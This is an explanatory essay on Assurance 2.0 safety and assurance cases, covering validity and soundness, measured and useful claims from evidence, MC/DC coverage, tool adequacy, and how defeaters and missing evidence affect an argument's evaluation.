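# Validity, Soundness and the Role of Evidence in Assurance Arguments

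## What is an assurance argument, and when is it valid or sound?

An assurance case is a documented argument, with its evidence and supporting material, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra observed in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require a documented case. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, has sections on medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail, aviation, oil and gas, and defence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write safety cases too.

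An assurance argument is needed because testing has limits. Regulators want catastrophic failures in a type of airliner to be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of the whole fleet, which means at most about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, to support that rate. Even a thousand copies tested in parallel would need more than a century. Much of the confidence must therefore come from reasons to think the system had few or no critical faults before testing began. An assurance argument sets out those reasons and connects them to the tests.

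Safety engineers began to ask for such an argument in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they gave it a structure, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). That paper, *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter version of the practice under the same name. The method borrows the terms validity and soundness from logic to name two checks on an argument. Checking validity includes confirming that evidence is present, while the merit of that evidence is judged as part of soundness.

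An assurance case has at least two audiences. Developers write it, ideally while they are still designing the system, and use it first to satisfy themselves that the system is safe. Evaluators and certifiers then recommend or decide whether the system goes into service. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that evaluators need to understand why the system has the claimed property, follow the argument as a whole, and examine the parts that worry them, but should not redo the developers' work. It also warns that an assurance case cannot supply reasons to believe a system is safe if the design contains none.

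*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) calls for outsiders to review the safety cases that AI companies write, because developers who argue for their own product are prone to confirmation bias and have an interest in the answer. The person who makes the final decision may be neither a developer nor an outside reviewer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that in AI companies this person will be an executive, possibly one with a limited technical background.

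### The parts of an argument

Take an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper. A team has tested its software and wants to claim that the test process was sound. It offers three supporting claims:

- the test oracle is sound (the oracle is whatever decides if the outcome of a test was correct);
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software under test is the software that will actually run.

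Each of these sentences is a claim, a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. "The test process is sound" is the parent claim, and the three beneath it are subclaims. These claims and the node that links them form an argument block, which is one step of the argument. The parent claim of one block serves as a subclaim in the block above, so the blocks form a tree with a single top claim, such as "the train is safe".

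The block also needs a narrative justification, which explains in writing why the parent claim follows from the subclaims, and a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step holds. Here the side-claim is that the three subclaims cover every threat to the soundness of the testing. Without it, a reader could accept all three subclaims and still wonder whether there was a fourth threat. For example, if the tests ran on a machine with different timing from the one in service, the test process would be unsound even if the oracle, the procedure and the software were all in order. Because the side-claim is written down, a reviewer who finds such a gap can challenge that claim directly.

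The lowest level of the tree is evidence, which consists of observations, measurements or experiments on the system, its design or its environment. For the claim about the oracle, the team might offer records of an extensive validation against the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (in the 2022 report) hold that such records are only data until something links them to a claim. They also want evidence packaged with details of the tools, test suite and software versions that produced it. A branch may also end in an assumption (a claim that the argument's authors explicitly mark as one), a reference to a separate subcase, or a doubt that they have examined and accepted. A recorded doubt or counterclaim attached to a point in the argument is called a defeater.

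Much of an assurance case stays outside the argument tree. The 2022 report uses an example from the assurance researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father if his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's version rests on four subclaims: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask specialists whether these are the right subclaims and whether they are enough. The specialists would set out the statistics and risk factors in a separate theory of how safely young men drive, and the argument would cite that theory and show that it applies to Tim. A theory here is a self-contained technical account that justifies a step in the argument.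 Most steps in an Assurance 2.0 argument are meant to rely on one, so the steps themselves can be very simple.

Assurance 2.0 also limits steps to five kinds, whereas in older practice a step could take any form its author liked. The five kinds go back to *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014), in which Bloomfield and Netkachova derived their blocks from the structures of real cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines them roughly as follows.

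- Concretion gives some part of a claim a more precise definition, for instance by replacing "safe" with a maximum rate of dangerous failures.
- Substitution turns a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object. In Bloomfield and Rushby's usage it also covers the case where one property guarantees another.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each component or each hazard.
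- Calculation, or proof, computes or proves some value in the claim.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim that the evidence directly supports.

A typical argument starts with concretion, then uses substitutions to work down from abstract descriptions of the system towards the system as built, and ends with evidence at the leaves. Decompositions appear wherever a claim needs splitting. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, counts the exact defeater as a sixth block. An exact defeater's lower claim is the negation of its upper claim, so refuting the lower claim establishes the upper one. For example, an argument can support the claim that a system is safe by refuting the claim that it is unsafe.

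### Validity and soundness in a logic textbook

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. They call it sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Consider this one:

1. Every aircraft that passes its annual inspection is free of faults.
2. This aircraft passed its annual inspection.
3. Therefore this aircraft is free of faults.

The argument is valid because nobody can consistently accept lines 1 and 2 and deny line 3. This would still be true if any other words replaced "aircraft", "inspection" and "faults". But line 1 is false, because inspectors miss things, so the argument is unsound. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument gives no good reason to believe it.

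If line 2 and the conclusion are swapped, so that the argument runs from "this aircraft is free of faults" to "this aircraft passed its annual inspection", the argument is no longer valid, because a faultless aircraft might never have been inspected. A reader can see this from the argument's form, without knowing anything about aviation. Checking soundness requires knowledge of the subject, since a reader must know something about aviation to reject line 1.

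### How the two words carry over

Assurance 2.0 reads every reasoning step as an "if … then" statement. With an arrow for "if … then", the block about testing becomes

side-claim → (subclaims → parent claim)

In words: provided that the three threats are the only ones, a sound oracle, a sound procedure and the right software together give a sound test process. The same statement can take a flatter form, with ∧ for "and":

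(side-claim ∧ subclaims) → parent claim

The two forms are logically equivalent, so the side-claim acts as another subclaim, despite its special position in the diagram. The step is wrong if the subclaims and side-claim could all be true while the parent claim is false.

The whole case then becomes a very elementary proof. Evidence steps supply the claims at the bottom, and each "if … then" statement leads from the claims beneath it to the one above, up to the top claim. The logic treats every claim as an indivisible unit, whatever its wording, so validity depends only on structure. The argument must be connected, with a single top claim and no circular reasoning. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or another permitted leaf, and the steps must fit together.

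Bloomfield and Rushby explain "fit together" with a claim C. If a block uses C, the part of the argument beneath it must deliver exactly C, not a slightly different C′. For example, the argument is invalid if the upper block relies on "the oracle is sound" but the lower one delivers "the oracle is sound for the braking functions". Their software, Clarissa/ASCE, nearly rules out this fault because both blocks point to the same box in the diagram and so share one sentence. If that sentence is "the oracle is sound" but the lower block's justification really covers only the braking functions, the argument is valid but unsound, and inspecting the boxes and arrows will not reveal the problem.

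In an assurance argument, unlike the aircraft example, each piece of reasoning is itself a premise, so most of what an engineer would call "checking the reasoning" falls under soundness rather than validity. This makes validity easy to achieve. A step from "the supplier has a good reputation" to "the software is safe" could pass the structural check as well as any other. Once an argument passes that check, however, every remaining doubt must concern a particular step, assumption or item of evidence, where a reviewer can find it. The authors' 2022 report draws the line somewhat differently, adding the term "fully valid" for arguments in which people have also judged every step to be deductive and have resolved all recorded doubts except those they mark as residual.

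Soundness also has a slightly different meaning in assurance than in logic textbooks. The textbook definition requires the premises to be true, whether or not anyone knows that they are. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people cannot know for certain that the premises of a safety argument are true, so they require each step to be justified well enough that people can accept it as true. A case could meet this standard and still contain a false premise that nobody had reason to suspect.

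Natural Language Deductivism treats an argument in ordinary language as an approximate deductive proof whose premises are reasonable or plausible rather than certain. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the phrase as a criticism, and many people who study everyday argument still doubt that such proofs are a good model for it. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride", but they require more than plausibility. The justification must be indefeasible, meaning it is so good that no credible new information would change the judgement. Doubts may remain, but the developers must have found them, examined them and concluded that they would not alter the decision. Developers and reviewers can also use this standard to decide when to stop.

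### Premises from thought and premises from observation

Reasoning steps and evidence steps are both premises, but people come to believe them in different ways. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call reasoning steps a priori, because a person believes them by thinking about the system, the claims and the justification, and understanding how they fit together. They call evidence steps a posteriori, because belief in them rests on observations or measurements of the system and its environment.

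In the testing example, a reviewer can judge by reasoning alone whether a sound oracle, a sound procedure and the right software would together make the test process sound, assuming nothing else threatens it. But the reviewer needs evidence to know whether anyone validated the oracle and what they observed when they did.

The separation is less clean than the two labels suggest, because a side-claim often needs its own evidence. When developers decompose a safety claim over a list of hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete. They usually support it with a record showing that a competent team carefully applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. The "if … then" statement is still judged by reasoning, but the claims in its "if" part may rest on observations several blocks further down the argument.

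Belief in a reasoning step comes from understanding it, so a tidy document is worth little if nobody understands its reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system, but faster schedules reduce scrutiny, and AI-generated text can look coherent with no human understanding behind it.

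Evidence steps are harder than reasoning steps to divide between the checks of validity and soundness. In a reasoning step, software can confirm that the claims match their neighbours, and people can judge the justification. An evidence step has no further claim beneath it to match, only a test report, a log or a set of measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe evidence steps as bridges from the world of observation to the world of logic, and hold that the methods of logic cannot assess them. A validity check could leave out the report entirely or confirm only that it exists, which takes no expertise. It could also cover the report's quality, but that requires the judgement that a structural check was meant to avoid. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby present this as a choice that the designers of a method have to make, since logic does not settle it.

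## What does an evidence incorporation block establish, and what is left to the block above it?

Bloomfield and colleagues chose a validity check that tests only whether evidence is present. The claim drawn directly from the evidence therefore has to be very limited, and Assurance 2.0 divides the work between two blocks. The lower block, an evidence incorporation block, turns the evidence into a claim about what somebody measured. The upper block, usually a substitution, derives a claim about what that measurement means for the system.

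The evidence incorporation block dates from 2014, when Bloomfield and Netkachova defined it as showing that evidence directly satisfies a claim. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015) kept that definition in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* and wrote that the block is typically used at the edge of the tree. Their diagram shows a claim P(X), meaning that system X has property P, above a node labelled "evidence incorporation" and a box labelled "Results R". Their rules for a well-formed tree allow evidence to connect to an argument node but never directly to a claim, so there is always a node in which to explain why the results satisfy the claim.

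How much the block establishes depends largely on the word "directly". A coverage report from a test campaign directly satisfies a claim about coverage. A hurried author might also use the report to support "the software contains no faults", and the definition doesn't limit how far a claim may go beyond its evidence. Netkachova and her co-authors planned to develop the default block into "a composite block for trusted evidence", so they presumably thought the plain version needed more structure.

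### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, call the claim directly above the evidence the measured claim. It records what the evidence is. The next claim up is the useful claim, which records what the evidence means. Three of their examples, collected from several reports, look like this:

| Evidence | Measured claim | Useful claim |
|---|---|---|
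| Tests based on the requirements | The tests achieved MC/DC coverage | There is no unreachable code |
| A series of n tests | There were no failures in n tests | The system has a reliability of 0.99 |
| A review of the requirements | We performed a requirements review | The requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour |

The amount of reasoning needed to get from one claim to the other varies a good deal. In the reliability example, ordinary statistics is enough. A system that failed in 1 per cent or more of uses would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. After 299 tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim a reliability of at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the tests resemble real use. The measured claim is just a count and includes none of this reasoning.

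The requirements review leaves much more to the upper block. A team can miss half the errors in a review and still truthfully claim to have performed it. The writer of the upper block has to explain why a review of this kind, by these people, makes it credible that the requirements are right.

### What MC/DC coverage measures, and why unreachable code matters

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the logical decisions in a program. A condition is a true-or-false test, such as "the wheels are on the ground", and a decision combines conditions to choose what the program does next. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must make every condition and every decision true at least once and false at least once, show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself, and use every entry and exit point of the program. DO-178C, the main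 guidance for software in commercial aircraft, specifies MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Suppose a program unlocks reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a maintenance switch is on. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Switch on | Reverse thrust unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
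| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, and the outcome changes, so the wheels alone can affect the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the lever, and tests 3 and 4 for the switch. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs as few as eleven tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

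In requirements-based testing, engineers write tests from the requirements, not the code. As the tests run, a tool records which decisions and conditions they exercise. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

Unreachable code belongs to the last group. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of debugging code that developers have disabled for operation. Engineers consider it hazardous because experience shows that a fault can make it reachable, with unpredictable consequences. A developer might, for instance, use a flag in memory to disable a routine that lets a test bench set the throttle. If a hardware fault flips that flag in flight, the aircraft will run code that no one has assessed for flight.

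If no input can reach a piece of code, no requirements-based test can exercise it, so it shows up as a gap in the coverage report. A report with no gaps therefore means that there is no unreachable code.

### The lower block: provenance and the measured result

In the 2024 revision of their report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby attach a side-claim about provenance to the evidence incorporation block. In the testing example, the subcase beneath that side-claim has to establish that:

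- the team tested the real artefact, and not an earlier build or a simplified model;
- the test oracle and any measuring equipment are trustworthy;
- the test procedure was sound, and the team carried it out correctly.

The block about a sound test process addresses nearly the same concerns as the provenance side-claim and could support it with few changes. Its branches also end in evidence, such as build logs and records of the oracle's validation. Each item needs its own evidence incorporation block, and someone could also question the provenance of the build logs. The questions stop where the developers mark an assumption or cite a separate subcase that others have already assessed.

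Besides the side-claim, the lower block has a narrative justification. Bloomfield and colleagues require this justification to show, indefeasibly, that the evidence delivers the measured result. A reviewer who finds the justification inadequate can attach a defeater to the block. The validity check tests only whether evidence is present, so people must still use judgement at this level before calling the argument sound.

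For a coverage report, some of that judgement is clerical. Someone must confirm that the report is for MC/DC rather than a weaker measure, and that it includes every file in the release. Gaps in coverage are harder to judge. Coverage is often below 100 per cent at first, and engineers then review the gaps. They may find, for example, defensive code that responds to a hardware fault the test rig cannot produce. Once they have explained such a gap, they may count it as closed, and the measured claim is then "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" even though some code never ran.

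That wording would be harmless for some purposes, but here any unreachable code would be among the code that never ran. If engineers closed a gap by arguing that the code is needed and could run, they have argued for part of the useful claim inside the measured claim, which was supposed to give a measurement. It is safer to list the exceptions in the measured claim and deal with them in the block above.

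Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of confidence depends on the measured claim being this plain. In their December 2025 report, they assume by default that the probability of the measured claim, given the evidence, is 1, because the claim should only record what the evidence is. Assessors may estimate the probability separately, and any doubt about the provenance side-claim enters as a further factor. The default seems reasonable for "the tool's report shows full coverage except for these twelve conditions", but much less reasonable for "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" when "achieved" depends on twelve engineering judgements.

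Normally the narrative in the lower block can cite an established theory of the test protocol, with its assumptions in a side-claim. If the protocol is new or contested, Bloomfield and Rushby say that evidence incorporation may be "premature". The developers then write a subargument to show that the protocol delivers the measured claim, and incorporate the evidence further down. A coverage report might therefore need a subargument in a field where the method is new, even if one block is enough where everyone accepts it.

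### The upper block: a theory of testing

The upper block takes the measured claim as its subclaim and derives the useful claim from it. Both claims concern the same code, but the property changes from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers usually justify such a step by appealing to a theory.

A theory of MC/DC testing has to explain how engineers perform the tests and evaluate the coverage, why the method is useful, which issues need care, and which claims the results can support. As in the example of Tim's driving, the argument only cites the theory and shows that it applies. If the theory is already generally accepted, reviewers of a new case need not examine it again.

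The conditions for applying the theory go into a side-claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the team must measure coverage on the executable object code rather than the source code. This matters because a compiler may add instructions, such as a check that an array index is within bounds and a branch for when it is not. A report based on source code could show full coverage even if that branch had never run, so the useful claim would not follow even though the measurement was accurate and its provenance was in order.

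The same measurement can support more than one useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the claim that the code contains no unintended functions, which depends more on how the engineers chose their tests. Tests written from the code would exercise an unwanted function as readily as a wanted one, and achieve full coverage with the unwanted function still in place. Tests written from the requirements should leave that function unexecuted, so that it shows up as a gap in coverage. The measured claim must therefore state that the tests came from the requirements, or the theory can't connect it to the useful claim. It makes sense to choose the useful claim and the theory first and use them to decide what the test team records.

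In this upper block, the developers also judge how strongly the measurement supports the useful claim. Confirmation measures, which are formulas for how far evidence raises belief in a claim or distinguishes the claim from its negation, help them do this.

### Wald's bullet holes

Writing down both claims can reveal that one of them is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group where to add armour so that more aircraft would survive. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in damaged aircraft that returned from combat and found 1.11 per square foot in the engines, 1.55 in the fuel system, 1.73 in the fuselage and 1.8 in the rest of the plane.

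Of the parts named, the fuselage had the most holes, so it seems natural to put the armour there. In Assurance 2.0 terms, "armour on the fuselage will best improve survival" is a useful claim, and it needs a measured claim beneath it. The obvious candidate is "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage". Because this claim is about damage rather than survival, the argument still needs something to connect the two.

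Looking for that connection reveals that every aircraft in the sample had survived. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the measured claim to "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage". One can then easily conclude that aircraft with heavy engine damage did not come back. Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group, recommended armour where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes.

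The example works, but I would question the corrected claim, because nobody measured what a fuselage can survive. A stricter measured claim would be "among the aircraft that returned, the fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engines or the fuel system". Inferring a claim about survival from this requires a theory, with a side-claim that enemy fire hit the different parts of the aircraft about evenly. If enemy gunners had rarely hit the engines, their low hole count would be weak evidence of how vulnerable they are. Bloomfield and Rushby's version puts part of this reasoning into the measured claim, where a reviewer is less likely to look for it.

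A team using the two-claim format could still write both claims, miss the error and armour the fuselage. But the format requires someone to justify in writing the step from damage to survival, and to add a side-claim about provenance, which should prompt the team to ask where the aircraft in the sample came from.

### Evidence assembly

Information about where evidence came from has to be kept with the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term evidence assembly for producing raw results, combining them into a single item of evidence, and attaching details of its origin to that item. They think engineers seldom recognise this as one activity and tend to divide its tasks somewhat arbitrarily between the argument and the data collection that supports it.

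Most evidence has to be aggregated from many items. DO-178C lists 71 objectives, which correspond roughly to claims that evidence would support in an assurance case. Some obviously range over many items, such as the objective that tests cover the high-level requirements. "Software load control is established" looks like a single observation, but its definition covers every file of executable code or parameter data that goes into the equipment, so someone has to check each file. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat aggregated evidence as the normal case. MC/DC coverage is also aggregated, over every decision in the program.

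Bloomfield and Rushby consider it workable to do all this inside the software that manages the argument, but they prefer separate tools, each made for one kind of evidence and closely linked to the argument tool. Their main worry is size, because assurance arguments are already large enough to overwhelm their readers. If developers can reach individual test results from within the argument tool, they may start to build the argument out of them. Questions such as "does every requirement have a test?" would then become branches of the tree, although developers can answer them with a query in a test-management tool.

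Updates are also easier to handle outside the argument. When a team reruns a few tests, evidence assembly recalculates the combined result and passes it on. As long as the measured claim still holds, nobody has to edit the argument.

Packaging also lets reviewers examine the results and the details of their origin together, then seal the package with a cryptographic checksum that reveals any later change to the contents. The argument still needs its provenance side-claim, because the checksum cannot show that the team tested the right build.

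Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of hazard analysis suggests how to avoid checking provenance twice, once during assembly and again in the subcase under the side-claim. They regard hazard analysis as a form of evidence assembly, so the argument uses the list of hazards and cites the record of how the team produced it, but does not include the analysis itself. Similarly, the subcase for test evidence could cite the review of the package without repeating it.

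The tree shows one box for what may be thousands of results. If somebody waived a test or explained away a coverage gap, that is recorded in the package but not in the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reviewers to make "deep dives" into the material outside the argument, and a reviewer who skips them will know only that the developers judged the package to be good.

### Where does the adequacy of tools belong?

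A coverage tool might mark a condition as exercised when it was not, and its report would look like any other. The developers therefore need to argue that the tool is adequate, but Assurance 2.0 has not settled where that argument belongs.

The May 2024 revision of Bloomfield and Rushby's confidence report puts trust in the oracle and the measuring equipment into the side-claim of the lower block. In a footnote to their report on defeaters, from the same month, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that tool adequacy could instead need an additional reasoning step between the measured claim and the useful claim, or could go into a side-claim of the upper block. They say that only further practical experience will show what to recommend. For formal verification, where a tool proves that source code satisfies a specification, Bloomfield and Rushby combine the claim and its evidence with supporting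 claims about the methods and tools, and treat the whole as a self-contained subcase. Their December 2025 report lists tool qualification among the conditions that side-claims in general may record.

The options differ mainly in how strong the measured claim can be. If the lower block covers the tool's adequacy, the claim can be "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage", because the side-claim has already ruled out a faulty tool. If the upper block covers it, the measured claim should be only "the tool reported MC/DC coverage", since nobody has yet given a reason to believe the report. With an extra step, the argument contains both claims, and the tool's adequacy justifies inferring the upper claim, that coverage was achieved, from the lower one, that it was reported.

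If the measured claim keeps its usual wording, the question of whether the tool is adequate seems to belong in the lower block, since the claim is false whenever the tool is wrong. But this makes the lower block considerably larger, because showing that a tool is adequate can take a long subcase with its own evidence. Putting the question in the upper block mixes two kinds of expertise, because a reviewer who understands the theory of testing and reachability would also have to judge whether version 4.2 of a particular product counts conditions correctly.

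Because one tool often produces evidence for many claims, it makes sense to write its subcase once and refer to it wherever it applies. Netkachova and colleagues' rules permit this, since a single claim may support several arguments. The developers would still have to decide which block refers to the subcase. The extra step makes the diagram longer, but it lets a reviewer who distrusts the tool challenge the move from "the tool reported" to "the tests achieved" without disputing the test records or the theory of testing.

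## What happens to the argument when evidence is missing, weak or contrary?

In Assurance 2.0, a measured claim counts as true as soon as its evidence is present. Bloomfield and colleagues write in their May 2024 report on defeaters that "validity considers only the presence of the evidence, not its merit". The merit of the evidence is assessed in the blocks above the claim.

Since this was a design choice, the check could be made stricter, for example by withholding the value "true" until an assessor has read and accepted the evidence. Clarissa/ASCE already has a mark that could be used for this. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's May 2024 report on confidence, users can mark an evidence step as "accepted" when they judge that its weight exceeds some threshold. If validity depended on that mark, a worthless test report would no longer pass. But two assessors could then disagree about whether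 the same argument is valid, and a program could not resolve the disagreement.

A middle course is to check automatically for particular kinds of evidence, rather than just for the presence of some document. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) translates an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, into a logic program and defines "adequacy" rules for it. One rule accepts the claim that testing conforms to DO-178C only if the case also records that the tests cover the requirements, that they passed, and that they achieved structural coverage. The program checks only the labels that developers (or a language model working from their text) have entered for each node, not the test report itself, so it can't detect when a label misdescribes the report.

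### The rules for true, false and unsupported

Before the team added defeaters, the tool needed only two values for a claim, true and unsupported. An unsupported claim may well be true, but the argument has not yet established it. To refute a doubt, the tool also needs the value false. The rules start at the leaves and work upwards:

| Part of the argument | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
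| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Reference to a separate subcase | The value of that subcase's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet |
| Measured claim | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Parent claim of a reasoning block | True if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Useful claim, when the measured claim and side-claim are true | True if the evidence is strongly favourable, unsupported if it is neutral, false if it is strongly unfavourable |
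| Useful claim in any other case | Unsupported |
| Claim challenged by an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim challenged by an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |

The last rule is a convention. Suppose developers design a system to tolerate two faults and accept the small risk of a third. The doubt is reasonable because a third fault could occur. Marking the doubt "false" removes it from the calculation, and the developers must separately justify that the risk is tolerable.

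The printed rule for measured claims has no side-claim, although Bloomfield and Rushby's confidence report from the same month attaches a side-claim about provenance to the evidence incorporation block. Read literally, the rule makes the measured claim true even if the subcase on provenance is empty. Bloomfield and colleagues probably don't intend this, because their definition of a valid argument also requires support for side-claims.

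### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

Suppose an argument includes the step "if the tests achieved MC/DC coverage, there is no unreachable code", but the tests did not achieve it. The program might still have no unreachable code, because the team may have left out a few tests. Inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. In classical logic, when A is false, "if A then B" is true whether or not B is, so it gives no information about B. The parent claim therefore becomes unsupported.

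Sometimes the subclaims are necessary as well as sufficient for the parent claim. If "both pumps work" rests on "pump 1 works" and "pump 2 works", a broken pump 1 does make the parent false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that falsehood could legitimately pass from subclaim to parent in such cases, but because Clarissa/ASCE does not interpret the wording of claims and cannot detect them, they advise developers to restructure the argument with an exact defeater, which states a claim's negation explicitly.

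A false claim lower in the argument therefore seldom makes the top claim false. A test that proves a component dangerous normally leaves "the system is safe" unsupported, just as it would be if nobody had run the test. How serious that is depends on the wording of the top claim. If the top claim is "the system is safe", the lack of support means that there is more work to do, but if it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", the lack of support amounts to the claim being false.

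### The evidence rule as a line of program

Bloomfield and colleagues also write the rules as a logic program, which is a list of facts and "if" statements from which a computer works out what it can prove. The evidence rule takes one line:

`measured_parent_claim :- evidence_present, -defeater`

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the minus sign means "it is false that". The computer can prove the measured claim if the evidence is present and the defeater is false. If no defeater points at the block, the translation omits the last term. The program includes `evidence_present` as a fact only when the evidence is available. Without that fact, the computer cannot prove the measured claim, which is how the program represents an unsupported claim.

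s(CASP), the solver that runs these programs, has two kinds of negation. `NOT defeater` would hold whenever the solver had failed to prove the defeater, so a doubt that nobody had investigated would not block the claim. `-defeater` holds only if the solver can prove that the defeater is false, so the same doubt blocks the claim until someone refutes it. This puts the burden of proof on those defending the claim.

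### Five coverage reports

The coverage argument from the previous section shows how much these rules can detect. Its measured claim is "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" and its useful claim is "there is no unreachable code". The side-claim on the upper block says that the team measured coverage on the executable object code. Here is what the rules give for five different states of the evidence:

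| Evidence | Measured claim | Useful claim |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Full coverage of the executable code | True | True |
| Full coverage, but of the source code | True | True, if the side-claim appears to have support |
| Full coverage, from tests that call each function directly | True | True, unless someone records that the evidence is neutral |
| A debugging routine that no input can reach | True | True, unless someone records that the evidence is unfavourable |

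**No report.** Of the four faulty cases, this is the only one that the check is sure to find without help. The measured claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the top. People still need to watch for links to empty templates, which might count as present because the rule does not define "present". They also need to watch for leftover assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers who are waiting for evidence can temporarily enter the useful claim as an assumption, to see whether the argument above it works. This is sensible during development, but assumptions count as true, so if everyone forgets about this one, the finished argument will pass the check with no coverage report.

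In the example of full coverage of the executable code, both claims are true whether or not anyone has opened the report. A person still has to decide that the report shows the measured claim is true and that the theory of testing applies, but the diagram looks the same before and after they do.

**Coverage of the source code.** If the side-claim has nothing beneath it, both it and the useful claim are unsupported, and the check correctly identifies the gap. If the team supports the side-claim with a record of how it configured the coverage tool, the claim drawn from that record counts as true because the record is present, and so do the claims above. This happens even if the record shows that the tool measured source code. If nobody wrote the side-claim, the check has nothing to examine. Someone who knows that compilers add branches can spot the mistake and attach a defeater. The useful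 claim then correctly becomes unsupported rather than false, because the executable may still contain no unreachable code.

Murugesan and colleagues' labels might catch this automatically, because each label names the object its claim is about. A rule could require coverage of the executable and reject coverage of the source. This check would work only if the person who filled in the label had noticed the difference.

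Engineers often test functions one at a time with a harness, a small program that calls each function directly. The harness will also exercise a function that nothing in the finished software ever calls. Coverage could therefore be full whether or not that function is unreachable in service. This makes the coverage report almost no evidence for or against the useful claim, even if the measurement is accurate and its provenance is in order. Under the published rules, the useful claim should then be unsupported, but a person has to recognise and record that the evidence is neutral. Otherwise, the default is to assume that the justification for the upper block is good.

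The coverage report shows that a debugging routine never ran, and the engineers confirm that no input can reach it. Bloomfield and colleagues call this counter-evidence, meaning evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. The measured claim would now be "the tests achieved full coverage except for the debugging routine", which is true. Once someone grades the evidence as strongly unfavourable, the useful claim becomes false. The rule requires the measured claim and side-claim to be true first, because a bad result from an untrustworthy measurement does not refute the useful claim.

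If the team keeps the original wording, "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage", the report contradicts the measured claim too. The presence rule still marks that claim true because the report is present. Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page summary of the method uses wording with a similar problem, "testing achieved MC/DC coverage with no faults". One failed test would make that claim false, but the rule can only mark a measured claim true or unsupported, so somebody has to notice the failure and attach a defeater. It is safer for the measured claim to give the number of tests and failures, whatever they are.

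### Is missing evidence a fault of validity?

A logic textbook would treat missing evidence as a lack of support for a premise, which does not affect validity. The argument about the inspected aircraft remains valid even if nobody can find the inspection certificate, because the conclusion still follows from the two premises. The certificate affects whether a reader should believe that the aircraft passed.

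The Assurance 2.0 rule can reasonably be defended because its evidence steps are premises, so when evidence is missing, a premise is missing. If the line "this aircraft passed its annual inspection" is removed from the aircraft argument, the conclusion no longer follows. A textbook author can restore the line by asserting it. A developer can do much the same by marking the claim as an assumption, which makes the argument valid. The two approaches differ only over unsupported claims that nobody has marked as assumptions.

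Bloomfield and Rushby are inconsistent about whether an incomplete argument is logically invalid. By the definition in their confidence report, it is, because some of its claims lack support. But the same report has a flow chart for assessing arguments in which "incomplete" and "logically invalid" are different outcomes. Developers with an incomplete argument may carry on in a "relaxed" mode, while those with an invalid one must go back and correct it. In the defeaters report, an argument is "open" if it has gaps or active defeaters and "closed" otherwise. The software's validity plugin checks closed arguments and gives feedback on open ones.

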